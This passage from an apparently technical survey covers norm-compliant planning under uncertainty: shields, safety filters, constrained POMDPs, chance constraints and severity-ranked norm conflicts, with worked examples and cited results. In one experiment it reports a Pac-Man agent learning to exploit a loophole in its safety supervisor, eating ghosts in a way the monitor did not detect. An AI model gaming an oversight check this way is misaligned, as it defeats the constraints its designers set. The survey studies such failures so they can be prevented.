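| Pac-Man with four ghosts, ghosts eaten | 2.28 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Pac-Man with four ghosts, games won | 81% | 78% | 88% |
| Pac-Man with four ghosts, average score | 2,581 | 2,023 | 2,212 |

In Gardener, when the agent looked one step ahead, more than half as many plants died as without a fix, because the agent had often already reached a place where every way forward did harm. In Pac-Man, looking one step ahead prevented nearly all violations, but the agent won fewer games than before. With six steps it won more. Its score was still 369 points lower than the trained agent's, but giving up ghosts, which are worth 200 points each, accounts for a loss of about 456 points, more than the whole gap.

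Looking further ahead takes longer to compute. For Gardener with frogs, the average computation time rose from 0.4 seconds per step at *k* = 1 to 6.5 seconds at *k* = 6, because the program has to consider every way the frogs might move. For Pac-Man, the average never exceeded 54 milliseconds.

Adam and Eiter also applied the method to a network router that should discard old news items and keep official content for a minimum time. In one of five scenarios, violations fell from 504 to 52 for the first rule and from 20 to none for the second, and the router found as many requested items in its store as before. In another scenario, it found seven instead of ten.

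The agent at the fork would still have taken route A if it had looked ahead only for violations. A plan of *k* steps doesn't have to reach the goal, so "take route A, then wait at the door" passes the check, and it starts with the agent's highest-valued action. Adam and Eiter counter such plans in Gardener by adding a reward for reaching the target and a penalty for returning to an earlier state.

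### Learning with the filter in place

If the agent at the fork had learned its values while the filter was running, it would have found that route A earns nothing and chosen route B, which earns 6. The same filter left the agent stranded at the door when the designer added it after the values were learned.

Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, prove that this holds in general. They consider a "perfect" filter, which replaces an action only if that action might take the agent out of the largest set of states from which it can stay safe forever. Every action passes through this filter, both during training and afterward. If the agent learns the best policy for the filtered environment, it gets as much reward as the best policy that never breaks the constraint.

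The filter doesn't change a policy that never chooses an unsafe action, so that policy gets the same reward with or without it. Any other policy, once filtered, behaves like some safe policy. The best reward achievable with the filter is therefore the best that a safe policy can achieve.

The theorem assumes that the agent observes its state, starts in the safe set, and faces dynamics and rewards that don't change. An agent that can't observe the state directly can meet the first condition by treating its exact belief as its state. A belief approximated by samples is not enough, because the filter could miss an unsafe state and would no longer be perfect.

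Oh and colleagues tested the idea with a simulated car on two tasks, using five random seeds. One filter used simulation to check whether the car could still stop safely after the proposed action. It allowed no violations in training, and the car earned at least as much reward as cars trained without a filter. A second filter used a learned estimate of safety and allowed some violations, but fewer than the unfiltered methods.

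In one of Neufeld's experiments, Pac-Man learned to exploit a loophole in the filter. It trained in the miniature maze with the filter on, and the filter stayed on afterwards. It won 80.5% of its games, compared with 46.6% when the filter was added after training, but it ate 0.138 ghosts per game. It had learned to enter a power pellet's cell at the same moment as a ghost, which the game treats as eating the ghost but the supervisor did not detect as a violation. When Neufeld also made the pellet's cell forbidden, Pac-Man ate no ghosts and won 81.2% of its games. An agent can learn to get around an imperfect filter while training under it, but has no chance to do so if the filter is added after training.

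The theorem also gives no limit on how long learning takes, and filters can slow it down. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) studies filters that replace an unsafe command with the nearest safe one. Many unsafe commands then have the same effect and reward, so the agent can't tell which was closer to acceptable. Markgraf and colleagues call this *action aliasing*. A designer can treat such a filter as part of the environment or build it into the policy. Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable values are the same either way, but aliasing harms learning more when the filter is in the policy. A common remedy is a penalty proportional to the size of each correction. With suitable remedies, building the filter into the policy matched or beat treating it as part of the environment in a range of tasks.

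A perfect filter requires a model, which a learning agent may not have. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, estimate a range for each transition probability from data and compute a shield for the worst case within those ranges. They prove that the shield allows exactly the policies that are safe in that worst case. More data narrows the ranges, so the agent can approach the highest reward that a safe policy can earn. Their results, like those of Oh and colleagues, are for agents that observe their state.

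*ProSh* (2025) gives a bound for shields based on a learned estimate of risk. If the estimate is wrong by at most *Δ*, policies under the shield can still match the best reward available within the limit on expected violation cost, but their own expected cost may exceed that limit by up to 2*Δ* + *Δ*/(1 − *γ*). With *Δ* = 0.001 and *γ* = 0.99, the bound on the excess is 0.102, about a hundred times the error in the estimate.

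### When a late filter is enough

A designer who can't retrain an agent can still work out whether a late filter would cost much. Let *V(b)* be the best value at belief *b* when the planner ignores the norm, and *Q(b, a)* the value of taking action *a* there, again ignoring the norm. Whenever the filter makes the agent take a worse action, the value still within its reach falls by *V(b)* − *Q(b, a)*. If the values are exact, and the task either ends or has discounted rewards, the filtered agent's expected reward is

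$$V(b_0)-\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\big(V(b_t)-Q(b_t,a_t)\big)\Big]$$

The agent with the reach-avoid shield gives up 10 − 6.5 = 3.5 when it checks at the fork. With probability 0.3, it then has to take route B and gives up another 10 − 6 = 4. Its expected reward is 10 − 3.5 − 0.3 × 4 = 5.3, as before.

No policy that obeys the norm can earn more than *V(b₀)*, so the filter can't lose more than this sum compared with planning under the norm. The real loss may be much smaller, as at the fork, where it is 0.7 and the sum is 4.7. But if simulations show that the sum is small, the designer can safely keep the filter. The sum is small when the agent's best action is rarely forbidden, or when an allowed action is usually nearly as good, as when the filter blocks one of two equally promising rooms. The sum also shows when an agent waits at the fork forever, since the agent loses another 1 at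 every step.

Small losses add up if the agent keeps running into the same prohibition. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that most shields of this kind step in only when the agent is about to do something unsafe, which can force the agent into safe but inferior behavior. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (2026) compares such a shield with repairing the controller once for each new obstacle. Over 200 runs of one benchmark, the repaired controller earned an average of 54.59 and the shielded one 51.30. The repaired controller took 95.7 seconds in total, including the repair, while the shielded one took 573.2 because the shield had to intervene each time the system met the same obstacle.

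A late filter is most useful when a norm appears after training and the agent can't stop working. Adam and Eiter recommend using their policy fixes in this situation until a new policy that accounts for the norm is ready.

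## What changes when the limit is on probability or expected cost?

If the two-room agent has no window and must not risk a violation, it can only listen. A designer who accepts some risk can penalize each violation, or set a limit on the probability or expected cost of violations. Penalties are simpler because they fit into an ordinary reward function.

### What a penalty can forbid

Suppose the agent has one step left and can also do nothing, for a reward of 0. If it has heard *n* more reports of "left" than of "right", the odds that the right room is empty are (17/3)^*n* to 1. Opening that room is worse than doing nothing only if the penalty is above

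$$10\times\left(\tfrac{17}{3}\right)^{n}$$

This is about 57 for a lead of one, 321 for two and 1,820 for three. If the agent has more steps left, a smaller penalty can make it listen again before it opens. But with any finite penalty, the agent opens the room once the lead is large enough, so no finite penalty forbids the act at every belief.

Penalties are also hard to choose. Jamgochian, Corso and Kochenderfer (2022) say in *Online Planning for Constrained POMDPs with Continuous Spaces through Dual Ascent* that the main drawback is that the designer has to decide how heavily costs count against rewards. A designer who wants a risk of at most 1% doesn't know in advance which penalty will produce it, and the right penalty changes whenever the rewards do.

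### Stating the limit itself

A constrained POMDP keeps costs separate from rewards. Each action has a cost *C(s, a)* of zero or more, and the planner looks for the policy with the highest expected reward among those whose expected total cost stays within a bound *ĉ*:

$$\max_\pi V_R^\pi(b_0)\quad\text{subject to}\quad V_C^\pi(b_0)\le\hat c$$

A chance constraint instead bounds the probability that the agent ever breaks the norm:

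$$\Pr(\text{at least one violation}\mid b_0,\pi)\le t$$

A limit on probability and a limit on expected cost are equivalent if entering a permanent "violated" state has a cost of 1, nothing else has a cost, and there is no discounting. They differ if the agent can break the norm repeatedly. Ten openings at a lead of two produce 0.30 violations on average, but the probability of at least one is 26%. A limit on the expected number is therefore at least as strict as the same limit on the probability, but discounting weakens it. With a discount factor of 0.95, a violation 20 steps away counts as 0.36 of a violation now, so the agent can satisfy the limit by delaying violations.

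### Finding the penalty that meets the limit

A Lagrange multiplier, written *λ*, is a penalty per unit of cost that an algorithm adjusts until the policy meets the limit. Suppose the two-room task ends after one opening, has no discounting, and limits the probability of a violation to 1%. The table shows the best rule for each penalty.

| Open at a lead of | Expected reward before penalty | Risk | Best if the penalty is |
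|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.50 | 15% | below 4.1 |
| 2 | 7.01 | 3.0% | 4.1 to 52.8 |
| 3 | 5.71 | 0.55% | 52.8 to 316 |
| 4 | 4.29 | 0.10% | 316 to 1,792 |

With a penalty of 40, the agent waits for a lead of two. Its risk of 3.0% is over the limit, so the algorithm raises the penalty. With a penalty of 60, the agent waits for a lead of three and its risk is below the limit, so the algorithm lowers the penalty. If the adjustments shrink at a suitable rate, the penalty settles at 52.8, where the two waiting rules are equally good.

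Neither rule has a risk of exactly 1%. The agent can use its full allowance by choosing between them at random before it starts, waiting for a lead of two with probability 0.18 and for a lead of three otherwise. This raises its expected reward from 5.71 to 5.95, and no policy within the limit does better.

Randomising can matter much more when there are few options. Suppose the limit is 10% and the agent must either open a room that has a 15% risk, for an expected reward of 8.5, or walk away with no reward. An agent that can't randomise has to walk away, but one that can will open the room with probability two-thirds, which brings the total risk to 10% and the expected reward to 5.7. The occupant's risk is 10% before the random draw, but either 15% or zero after it.

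Lee, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search for Constrained POMDPs*, derive the adjustment rule from a linear program like that of Svegliato and colleagues, but with beliefs in place of states. Solving it directly is usually impractical, so they solve its dual:

$$\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\big[V_\lambda(b_0)+\lambda\hat c\,\big]$$

Here *V_λ* is the best value in an ordinary POMDP with rewards *R* − *λC*. The expression in brackets is a convex, piecewise linear function of *λ*, so an algorithm can move downhill without getting stuck. To find the downhill direction, it only has to check whether the current policy's expected cost is above or below the limit.

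The multiplier never has to exceed

$$\frac{R_{\max}-R_{\min}}{\tau(1-\gamma)}$$

if some policy keeps its expected cost at least *τ* below the limit. The two-room agent can always listen forever without breaking the norm, so *τ* can be the limit itself. With rewards between −1 and 10 and a discount factor of 0.95, the ceiling is 220/*ĉ*, which is 4,400 for a limit of 0.05. As the limit approaches zero, the ceiling grows without bound.

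### Tree search with a cost limit

Lee and colleagues combine this adjustment with POMCP, so the planner needs only a simulator. Their algorithm, CC-POMCP, chooses each action as follows:

1. Draw a state from the current belief and simulate a run. At each point in the search tree, take the action with the highest estimated reward minus *λ* times its estimated cost, plus a bonus for actions the search has rarely tried.
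2. Update separate averages of total reward and total cost for every action in the run.
3. Find the action that now looks best for the agent's next step. If its estimated cost is above the limit, raise *λ*. If it is below, lower *λ*.
4. Repeat until time runs out. If several actions are nearly tied, choose among them at random, with probabilities that bring the expected cost as close as possible to the limit.
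5. Act, then calculate how much of the limit remains.

The last step has to take the lottery into account. If the agent chose action *a* with probability *π(a)*, its new limit is

$$\hat c_{\text{next}}=\frac{\hat c-\pi(a)\,c(a)-\sum_{a'\neq a}\pi(a')\,Q_C(a')}{\gamma\,\pi(a)}$$

where *c(a)* is the immediate cost of *a* and *Q* with the subscript *C* is the estimated total cost of each alternative. In the two-room lottery, an agent that has drawn the lead of two continues under a limit of 3.0%, because the draw already balanced that risk against the safer rule.

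A simpler planner could maximize reward and exclude any action whose estimated cost is over the limit. Lee and colleagues used such a planner as a baseline and found that it mostly acted at random, because its early simulations were so poor that every action seemed to exceed the limit. They compared it with CC-POMCP on Rock Sample, with a cost of 1 for each rock check and each action with a negative reward, and a limit of 1. On a version with over seven million states, the average cost was 0.69 for CC-POMCP and 16.27 for the baseline.

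CC-POMCP was also tested on the video game Pong, where the agent can see the state. The agent's costs rose as its paddle moved away from the centre.

| Cost limit | Average cost | Agent's score | Opponent's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 (no real limit) | 133.0 | 21.0 | 0.0 |
| 100 | 99.9 | 20.7 | 1.4 |
| 50 | 50.0 | 20.7 | 2.8 |
| 30 | 30.4 | 13.2 | 13.2 |
| 20 | 25.4 | 2.2 | 20.1 |

The agent's average cost stayed close to the limit until the last row, where it was about a quarter too high. Zhitnikov and Indelman (2024), in *Anytime Probabilistically Constrained Provably Convergent Online Belief Space Planning*, point out that methods of this kind guarantee that the agent stays within the limit only once the search has converged, which strictly speaking takes infinite time. A large multiplier can make this worse, because the combined values then vary more between simulations. *Threshold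 UCT* (2024), a later paper on tree search for cost-constrained problems, reports that its algorithm performs much better than earlier ones and needs fewer samples.

### When the limit applies only at the start

Ho, Becker and colleagues (2023) argue in *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* that even a perfect solution to a constrained POMDP can behave badly. In their example, a rover must pass through one of two tunnels. Tunnel A offers the higher reward but has a 50% chance of being rocky, and rocks damage the wheels at a cost of 10. Tunnel B is certainly clear. The limit on expected cost is 5, and the rover's sensor is right 80% of the time.

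If the sensor indicates rocks in tunnel A, the expected cost of going through it is 8. The optimal policy sends the rover in anyway. At the start, the two possible readings were equally likely, and the expected cost after a clear reading is only 2, so the average is

$$0.5\times 8+0.5\times 2=5$$

Ho and colleagues call this behaviour *stochastic self-destruction*. Whenever the reading is bad, the rover knowingly exceeds the limit, and runs with good readings offset the excess. The rover resembles the agent that opened a room after an alarm because its designer had approved the whole plan in advance. Banning randomised policies does not prevent this, since the rover's policy is already deterministic.

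Planning again after each observation is not enough either. In a simplified version of the example, the rover earns 12 if it takes tunnel A regardless of the reading and 10 if it chooses B at the outset. Both have an expected cost of 5. If the rover plans for A and then replans after a bad reading, it switches to B too late to get the full reward. It averaged 6.1 in simulation, less than the 10 it would have earned by choosing B at the outset.

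Their remedy is to apply the limit after every possible history. The agent keeps a remaining budget *d*, which starts at *ĉ*, and at every belief the expected cost of the rest of the plan must fit within it:

$$V_C^\pi(b)\le d,\qquad d_{\text{next}}=\frac{d-C(b,a)}{\gamma}$$

After a bad reading, the rover still has a budget of 5, so it can't take a tunnel with an expected cost of 8. After a good reading, it may take tunnel A, which has an expected cost of 2.

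The planner now pairs each belief with a budget, much as it pairs each belief with a monitor state for a forbidden sequence. Ho and colleagues prove that the Bellman principle holds for these pairs and that the agent never needs to randomise. Each option it might randomise over must fit the budget by itself, so the agent can take the best one.

The budget records the cost the agent expected when it acted. If the rover crosses ground with a 20% chance of rocks, it deducts 2 from the budget, even if it then discovers a broken wheel. The rule therefore limits the risks an agent knowingly takes, but actual damage can still exceed the limit.

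Ho and colleagues compared their algorithm, ARCS, with a near-optimal planner for ordinary constrained POMDPs. In the table, an overrun is a run in which the budget fell below zero.

| Task | Limit at start: overruns | Reward | Same, replanning at each step: overruns | Reward | ARCS: overruns | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified tunnels | 51% | 12.00 | 0% | 6.12 | 0% | 10.00 |
| Three tunnels | 50% | 1.61 | 31% | 1.22 | 0% | 1.03 |
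| Tiger, limited listening | 75% | −1.69 | 14% | −2.98 | 0% | −5.75 |
| Rock Sample, 4 rocks | 51% | 10.43 | 78% | 1.68 | 0% | 6.52 |
| Rock Sample, 7 rocks | 41% | 11.98 | 18% | 9.64 | 0% | 11.77 |
| Rock Sample, 8 rocks | 36% | 10.78 | 20% | 11.17 | 0% | 6.61 |

Avoiding overruns barely lowered the reward with seven rocks, but lowered it by over a third with four or eight. It also didn't always reduce harm. In the simplified tunnels, the rover earned a sixth less reward with ARCS than with the ordinary planner, but its average cost only fell from 5.2 to 5.0. With three tunnels, the average cost fell from 1.01 to 0.44. In the Tiger task, the costs came from listening, so we can infer little from the result about prohibitions on opening doors.

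ARCS may also never finish on some problems, and it improves slowly on large ones. On a Rock Sample task with about 248,000 states, it found within five minutes only a policy that goes straight to the exit.

### Limits on what the agent may come to believe

A chance constraint limits the risk averaged over everything the agent might observe. Zhitnikov and Indelman (2023), in *Risk Aware Adaptive Belief-dependent Probabilistically Constrained Continuous POMDP Planning*, object that this average hides how the risk varies with the observation. A plan that leaves the agent with a 10% risk of disaster whatever it observes has the same total risk as one where, 10% of the time, the agent receives an observation after which disaster is certain, and otherwise faces no risk.

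Their constraint has two parameters. Each belief along a sequence must give a probability of at least *δ* to being in a safe state, and a sequence that meets this requirement must occur with probability at least 1 − *ε*:

$$\Pr\big(\text{every belief in the sequence gives safety at least }\delta\big)\ge 1-\varepsilon$$

In the earlier example of the room with a 15% risk and a free test, setting *δ* to 0.8 means that no belief may carry a risk above 20%. A chance constraint of 20% would allow the agent to take the test and then open the room whatever the result. The new constraint forbids that plan unless *ε* is at least the probability of an alarm, 0.255.

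With *ε* = 0, the agent may open the room after a clear test. It may also open the room without testing, because a 15% risk is acceptable. The constraint therefore stops the agent from ignoring an alarm, but an agent rewarded for opening the room still has a reason to avoid the test.

The same framework can limit measures other than probability. One is conditional value at risk, the average outcome among the worst cases. For a robot near an obstacle, this can measure how far it might run into the obstacle, so a serious crash counts for more than a scrape.

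The constraint can also be quick to check. Suppose the planner samples 100 sequences of observations and *ε* is 0.05. It can reject an action after the sixth failure or accept it after the 95th success, without examining the rest. Zhitnikov and Indelman contrast this with an earlier pruning test for chance constraints, which could leave in actions that violated the limit, so the planner had to check the remaining actions again. In their simulations, the new method was much faster than the baseline and avoided collisions equally well.

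Zhitnikov and Indelman's 2024 paper brings these constraints into tree search and corrects an error in how the search estimates values. A tree search usually estimates the value of a belief by averaging all the simulations that passed through it, including those that later took unsafe actions. Suppose 40 simulations took an unsafe action and earned 10 on average, while 60 took safe actions and earned 5. The average is 7, but an agent that takes only safe actions can expect 5. When their algorithm removes an unsafe action from the tree, it also subtracts that action's contribution from every average above it.

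The search can then stop at any time and return an action that meets the constraint within the tree built so far. This guarantee doesn't cover observations the search hasn't sampled or errors in its particle beliefs.

### Why a shield cannot do both jobs

A planner with a probability limit chooses the whole policy, so it can accept more risk in one branch if another is safer. A shield has to enforce the limit without knowing the agent's plans. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem for agents that observe their state.

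Suppose a fair coin sends an agent to one of two rooms, where it can comply with a norm or break it, and the probability of a violation may not exceed 50%. The agent stays within the limit if it plans to break the norm in only one room, whichever that is. If it plans to break the norm in both, a violation is certain and the plan exceeds the limit.

When an agent in the left room proposes to break the norm, the shield can't tell what the agent would have done in the right room. If the shield blocks the violation, it interferes with an agent that was within the limit. If it allows violations in both rooms, it lets through an agent that exceeds the limit. Heck and colleagues prove that for any limit strictly between 0 and 1, there are problems in which no shield can keep every agent within the limit without interfering with compliant ones. With a limit of zero, a shield can do both.

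A process with observed states is a POMDP with perfect sensors, so the result also rules out a general shield of this kind for agents that can't fully observe the state.

Heck and colleagues therefore offer shields that make assumptions about the branches they can't observe. An *optimistic* shield assumes the agent behaves as safely as possible there, and a *pessimistic* one assumes it behaves as dangerously as possible. In one of their examples, an agent can face up to three successive risks of 10%, and only the last is unavoidable. The limit is 20%, and the agent proposes to take the first risk with probability one half.

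If the agent then avoids the second risk, its total risk is 14.5%, so the optimistic shield allows the proposal. If it takes the second risk, the total is 23.05%, so the pessimistic shield blocks the proposal.

The pessimistic shield always keeps the agent within the limit but may block compliant agents. The optimistic shield never blocks a compliant agent but may let the total risk exceed the limit. It keeps a running total of the extra risk from each choice, weighted by the probability of reaching that point:

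$$\sum_k \Pr(\text{history up to step } k)\,\big[\text{lowest risk after choice } k-\text{lowest risk before it}\big]$$

In the coin example, each violation adds 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 to the total on its own path, which equals the limit. The optimistic shield therefore allows both violations, and the agent breaks the norm every time.

A third kind of shield avoids guessing by keeping a list of the choices it has allowed in every branch. It starts with only the safest actions, then goes through recorded behaviour and considers adding each choice it finds. It adds a choice if the most dangerous agent it would then permit still stays within the limit. In the coin example, it would allow whichever violation came first in the records and block the other. The order matters because a choice of little use to the agent can use up allowance needed for a more useful one.

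The shield can also learn while the agent is operating, but it can apply changes only after a run ends. If it updated during a run, it could add a violation in whichever room the coin flip had determined.

Heck and colleagues tested the shields, with a limit of 20%, on agents trained only for reward. The table gives the share of the agent's choices that each shield allowed, followed by the probability of reaching a bad state.

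| Task | Risk without shield | Pessimistic | Optimistic | Built from records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery corridor with a pit | 12.5% | 2%, 0% | 100%, 12.5% | 97%, 12.5% |
| Power management | 47.9% | 77%, 0% | 100%, 16.5% | 91%, 9.7% |
| Drone delivery, smaller grid | 24.0% | 21%, 0% | 100%, 24.2% | 66%, 20.0% |
| Drone delivery, larger grid | 91.2% | 16%, 0% | 97%, 58.6% | 74%, 20.0% |

The pessimistic shield was about as restrictive as a shield that allows only the safest actions, even in the corridor, where the agent was already within the limit. The optimistic shield's 16.5% for power management probably looks better than it should, because the shield had allowed everything and the simulations lasted only 50 steps. With an agent that acted at random in the corridor and a limit of 5%, the optimistic shield again allowed every choice, because each path a random agent takes is so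 unlikely that the weighted total hardly grows. The agent fell into the pit 73% of the time.

The shields built from records used the allowance much better and never exceeded it. Most came close to their final permissiveness after 40,000 recorded steps. They require the lowest achievable risk from every state, which took less than a second to compute in these tests. With hidden states, a designer would need that figure for every belief, and in most problems a planner can only estimate or bound it.

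## What should the agent do when every option breaks a norm?

An agent that is allowed to take small risks will sometimes be unlucky. For example, a robot might accept a 4% chance of sliding to the edge of a pit, where every move has a 30% chance of sending it over. If it slides there, every action exceeds a 5% risk limit, so a shield enforcing that limit would block them all.

If the limit is zero and the model is right, bad luck alone can't leave the agent with only norm-breaking options, because every allowed action keeps it in the winning region whatever happens. But the agent may start outside that region, for example if somebody switches it on in a corridor where it must immediately open a room.

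Norms can also conflict. Suppose the two-room agent has heard one report of "left" when somebody in the hall needs a first-aid kit. Each room has a kit, and a second norm requires the agent to fetch one at once. Opening the right room breaks the norm against opening the occupied room with probability 0.15, and opening the left room breaks it with probability 0.85. Any other action certainly breaks the norm to fetch a kit. If the designer forbids every action that might break a norm, the agent has no allowed actions.

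A hard constraint doesn't help here, because it leaves the Bellman equation no actions to maximize over and does not distinguish a 15% risk from an 85% risk. Maximizing the probability of obeying every norm would at least favour the right room, but it fails when full compliance is impossible. Kasenberg and Scheutz's vacuum robot must keep every room clean at all times, but a person keeps making messes and the robot has to recharge. Every policy obeys this norm with probability zero, so this objective gives all policies the same score.

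Stopping is not always a safe default either. Van Riemsdijk and colleagues' filter stops an agent when every option breaks a norm. This works if the agent's norms only prohibit actions, but an agent that stops in the hall has failed to fetch the kit. Gasparini, Norman and Kollingbaum (2017) point out in *Severity-sensitive norm-governed multi-agent planning* that the world may change for the worse unless the agent acts.

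### Duties that follow a violation

A contrary-to-duty norm specifies what an agent must do after it has broken another norm. In an example Gasparini and colleagues take from rules for holiday cottages, there must be no fence, but if there is one, it must be white. An owner who puts up a fence breaks the first rule, but under the second a white fence is still better than a brown one. AIhub's *#IJCAI2025 distinguished paper* (2025) gives a driving example. A car must keep 10 metres from the vehicles in front and behind, and if the one behind is closer than that, the car should slow down to leave more space in front.

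Such norms cause trouble for planners that enforce a single temporal logic formula. If the formula is "never a fence, and any fence must be white", putting up a fence of any colour makes it permanently false, so the planner then has no reason to make the fence white. *On Normative Reinforcement Learning via Safe Reinforcement Learning* tested a method based on temporal logic in a resource-collecting game and found this kind of problem, which Neufeld's normative supervisor can handle.

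Hidden states add another difficulty, because the agent may not know whether it has broken the first norm. Suppose the two-room agent must close the door immediately if it has opened the occupied room, but never observes whether the room it opened was occupied. If it opened the right-hand room after one report of "left", the duty applies with probability 0.15. If closing the door has a reward of −1 and neglecting the duty has a penalty of 20, the agent should close the door whenever that probability is above 0.05.

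### Ranking violations by severity

Gasparini and colleagues plan for a team that guards a harbour with drones, helicopters and patrol boats. The team has five norms:

1. A drone must always monitor the restricted area.
2. If no drone is monitoring it, a helicopter must.
3. If the team detects an unauthorized boat, at least one agent must intercept it.
4. If nobody intercepts the boat, somebody must report it to headquarters.
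5. Drones must not reveal their location.

Norms 2 and 4 are contrary-to-duty norms. A drone that intercepts a boat reveals its location, so if no other agent is free, the team has to break either norm 3 or norm 5.

The designer specifies which violations are more severe, without giving them numbers. Here violations of norms 3 and 4 are the most severe, followed by norm 2, then norms 1 and 5. State A is better than state B if B breaks at least one norm that A obeys, and any norm broken only in A is less severe than some norm broken only in B. Gasparini and colleagues prove that these preferences are transitive and never form a cycle, so an algorithm can sort the states into ranks.

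| Norms broken | Rank (1 is best) |
|---|---|
| none | 1 |
| 1 and 5 | 3 |
| 1 and 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 6 |
| 1 and 3 | 7 |
| all five | 15 |

Failing to intercept a boat is therefore worse than breaking both norm 1 and norm 5. But a planner that used each state's rank as a penalty and summed the penalties could still choose the gravest violation, as in these three histories of three steps each.

| History | Ranks visited | Sum of ranks | Steps at rank 6 | Steps at rank 4 |
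|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 6, 1 | 8 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 4, 4, 1 | 9 | 0 | 2 |
| C | 4, 3, 3 | 10 | 0 | 1 |

The sum favours history A, the only one that reaches rank 6. Gasparini and colleagues instead compare the number of steps at the worst rank, then at the next worst, and so on, which makes C the best and A the worst. They write this as a reward of

$$R(s,a)=-\varepsilon^{\,m-\mathrm{rank}(s)}$$

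where *m* is the worst rank and *ε* is so small that no number of milder violations can add up to a graver one. They compare this to security classifications, under which revealing one top-level document is worse than revealing any number of documents from a lower level.

When outcomes are uncertain, the planner compares the expected numbers of steps, so even a tiny increase in the chance of a grave violation outweighs a milder violation that is certain. If opening the occupied room is worse than failing to fetch the kit, the agent in the first-aid example must leave both doors shut, even after three hundred reports of "left". If failing to fetch the kit is worse, it opens the right room.

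Breaking two equally severe norms at the same moment can also rank as worse than breaking one and then the other, an odd effect that Gasparini and colleagues acknowledge.

### Planning for a team with partial views

Each member of the team has its own observations and must act on those alone. This makes the problem a decentralized POMDP, for which even finding a nearly optimal plan is intractable. Gasparini and colleagues therefore adapt a faster method, called point-based policy generation, that does not guarantee a good plan. It starts with the last step and works backwards:

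1. Choose beliefs that are likely to arise at this step.
2. For each combination of the agents' actions, create a candidate plan. In it, each agent picks its next sub-plan at random, with probabilities that depend on what it observes.
3. Improve one agent's probabilities at a time, holding the others fixed, until no agent can improve the plan alone.
4. Keep the best few plans as sub-plans for the step before.

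In step 3, the planner uses the severity ranking to order a sequence of linear programs. The first minimizes the expected number of steps at the worst rank. The second does the same for the second-worst rank without worsening the result for the first, and so on down the ranks. Suppose plan A has 0.1 expected grave violations and no minor ones, while plans B and C have no grave violations but 2 and 1 expected minor ones, respectively. The first program eliminates A, and the second chooses C.

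A "greedy" version stops at the first rank of violation the team cannot avoid, which saves time but does not optimize for milder violations. Gasparini and colleagues compared it with a single linear program that gives each rank a fixed weight. If the weights are far enough apart, the single program gives the same answer as the full sequence, but there is no known rule for choosing the weights.

They also changed how the planner chooses beliefs in step 1. The standard approach simulates the team, partly as if its members could see everything and coordinate perfectly, and uses the states they reach. The *most-critical-states* heuristic keeps only states that are likely enough and have bad enough expected violations, then rescales their probabilities, so the planner concentrates on situations in which the team might break its most serious norms. For example, if the simulations reach a harmless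 state 90% of the time and two dangerous ones 6% and 4% of the time, the planner drops the harmless state and gives the dangerous ones probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4.

In the experiments, an agent detected a boat in its area with probability 0.15 per step, or 0.75 if it was monitoring. Interceptions and reports took two steps and succeeded 80% of the time. Each plan covered 20 steps, and each result is an average of 20 runs. With two agents and three boats, the team could not intercept every boat if they all entered at once, so its best response was for one agent to intercept and the other to report. With three agents, the team might have to choose between intercepting all three boats and continuing to monitor the area.

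| Agents | Boats | Single program, standard beliefs | Single program, critical states | Greedy, standard beliefs | Greedy, critical states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 32 s | 27 s | 31 s | 24 s |
| 3 | 2 | 185 s | 147 s | 112 s | 80 s |
| 3 | 3 | 7,609 s | 5,376 s | 4,985 s | 3,236 s |

Together, the two changes cut planning time by 57% in the hardest case, with no significant difference in plan quality. Gasparini and colleagues also scored random plans, on a scale where each step at the worst rank counts as 1 and milder ranks count for almost nothing. Random plans scored between −0.24 and −0.91, while plans from the greedy planner with critical states scored around −10⁻²⁰ to −10⁻¹⁹, so the planned teams almost never reached the worst rank. But random plans are easy to beat, so the experiments are better evidence of time saved than of how close the plans were to the best possible.

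The method considers only norms and gives the team no other reward. It evaluates one state at a time, so norms about deadlines or sequences require extra monitor states.

### Giving each violation a price

Kasenberg and Scheutz let their vacuum robot suspend a norm temporarily. At every step, the robot decides whether to keep or suspend each norm. If it suspends a norm, the norm's automaton stays in its current state and the robot incurs a penalty equal to the norm's weight. The robot minimizes its total penalty, with later penalties discounted by a factor of 0.99 per step. It can also revise earlier decisions about which norms to suspend in light of what happened afterwards.

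The weights are 1 for keeping rooms clean, 5 for not interrupting people, 200 for avoiding damage to the robot and 40,000 for preventing injuries.

| Situation | Robot's choice | Cost | Alternative | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A puddle would damage the robot but will dry in three steps | wait | 2.97 | vacuum it | 200 |
| Broken glass, and the robot can't warn the person | vacuum it | 200 | leave it for one step | at least 5,001 |
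| Broken glass, and the robot can warn a person who may be on the phone | warn them and leave the glass | 103.96 | vacuum it | 200 |

In the last case, the robot leaves the glass on the floor forever. It breaks the cleaning norm at every later step, but discounting limits the total for that norm to 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. With a discount factor of 0.995, the same calculation gives a total of about 204 for warning the person and leaving the glass, so the robot would vacuum up the glass instead. Kasenberg and Scheutz acknowledge that discounting future wrongs is debatable.

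Under weights, unlike under a severity ranking, small violations can add up to a large one, and the agent can accept a small enough risk of a grave violation. In the first-aid example, an agent using weights would open the room on the right if the norm against opening the occupied room had less than 6.7 times the weight of the duty to fetch the kit. After three reports of "left", it would open that room even if the norm had up to about 180 times the weight of the duty.

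### Falling back on the safest actions

Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give their shield a rule for when no action is safe enough. Let *p(s, a)* be the highest achievable probability of staying safe for the next 100 steps after taking action *a* in state *s*. The shield normally allows every action for which this is at least 0.95. If there are none, it allows

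$$\{\,a : p(s,a)\ge \max_{a'}p(s,a')-0.01\,\}$$

For example, if three actions have safety probabilities of 0.900, 0.895 and 0.800, the shield allows the first two. If the designer treated both norms in the first-aid example as one safety requirement, a shield that used the agent's belief would allow only the right room.

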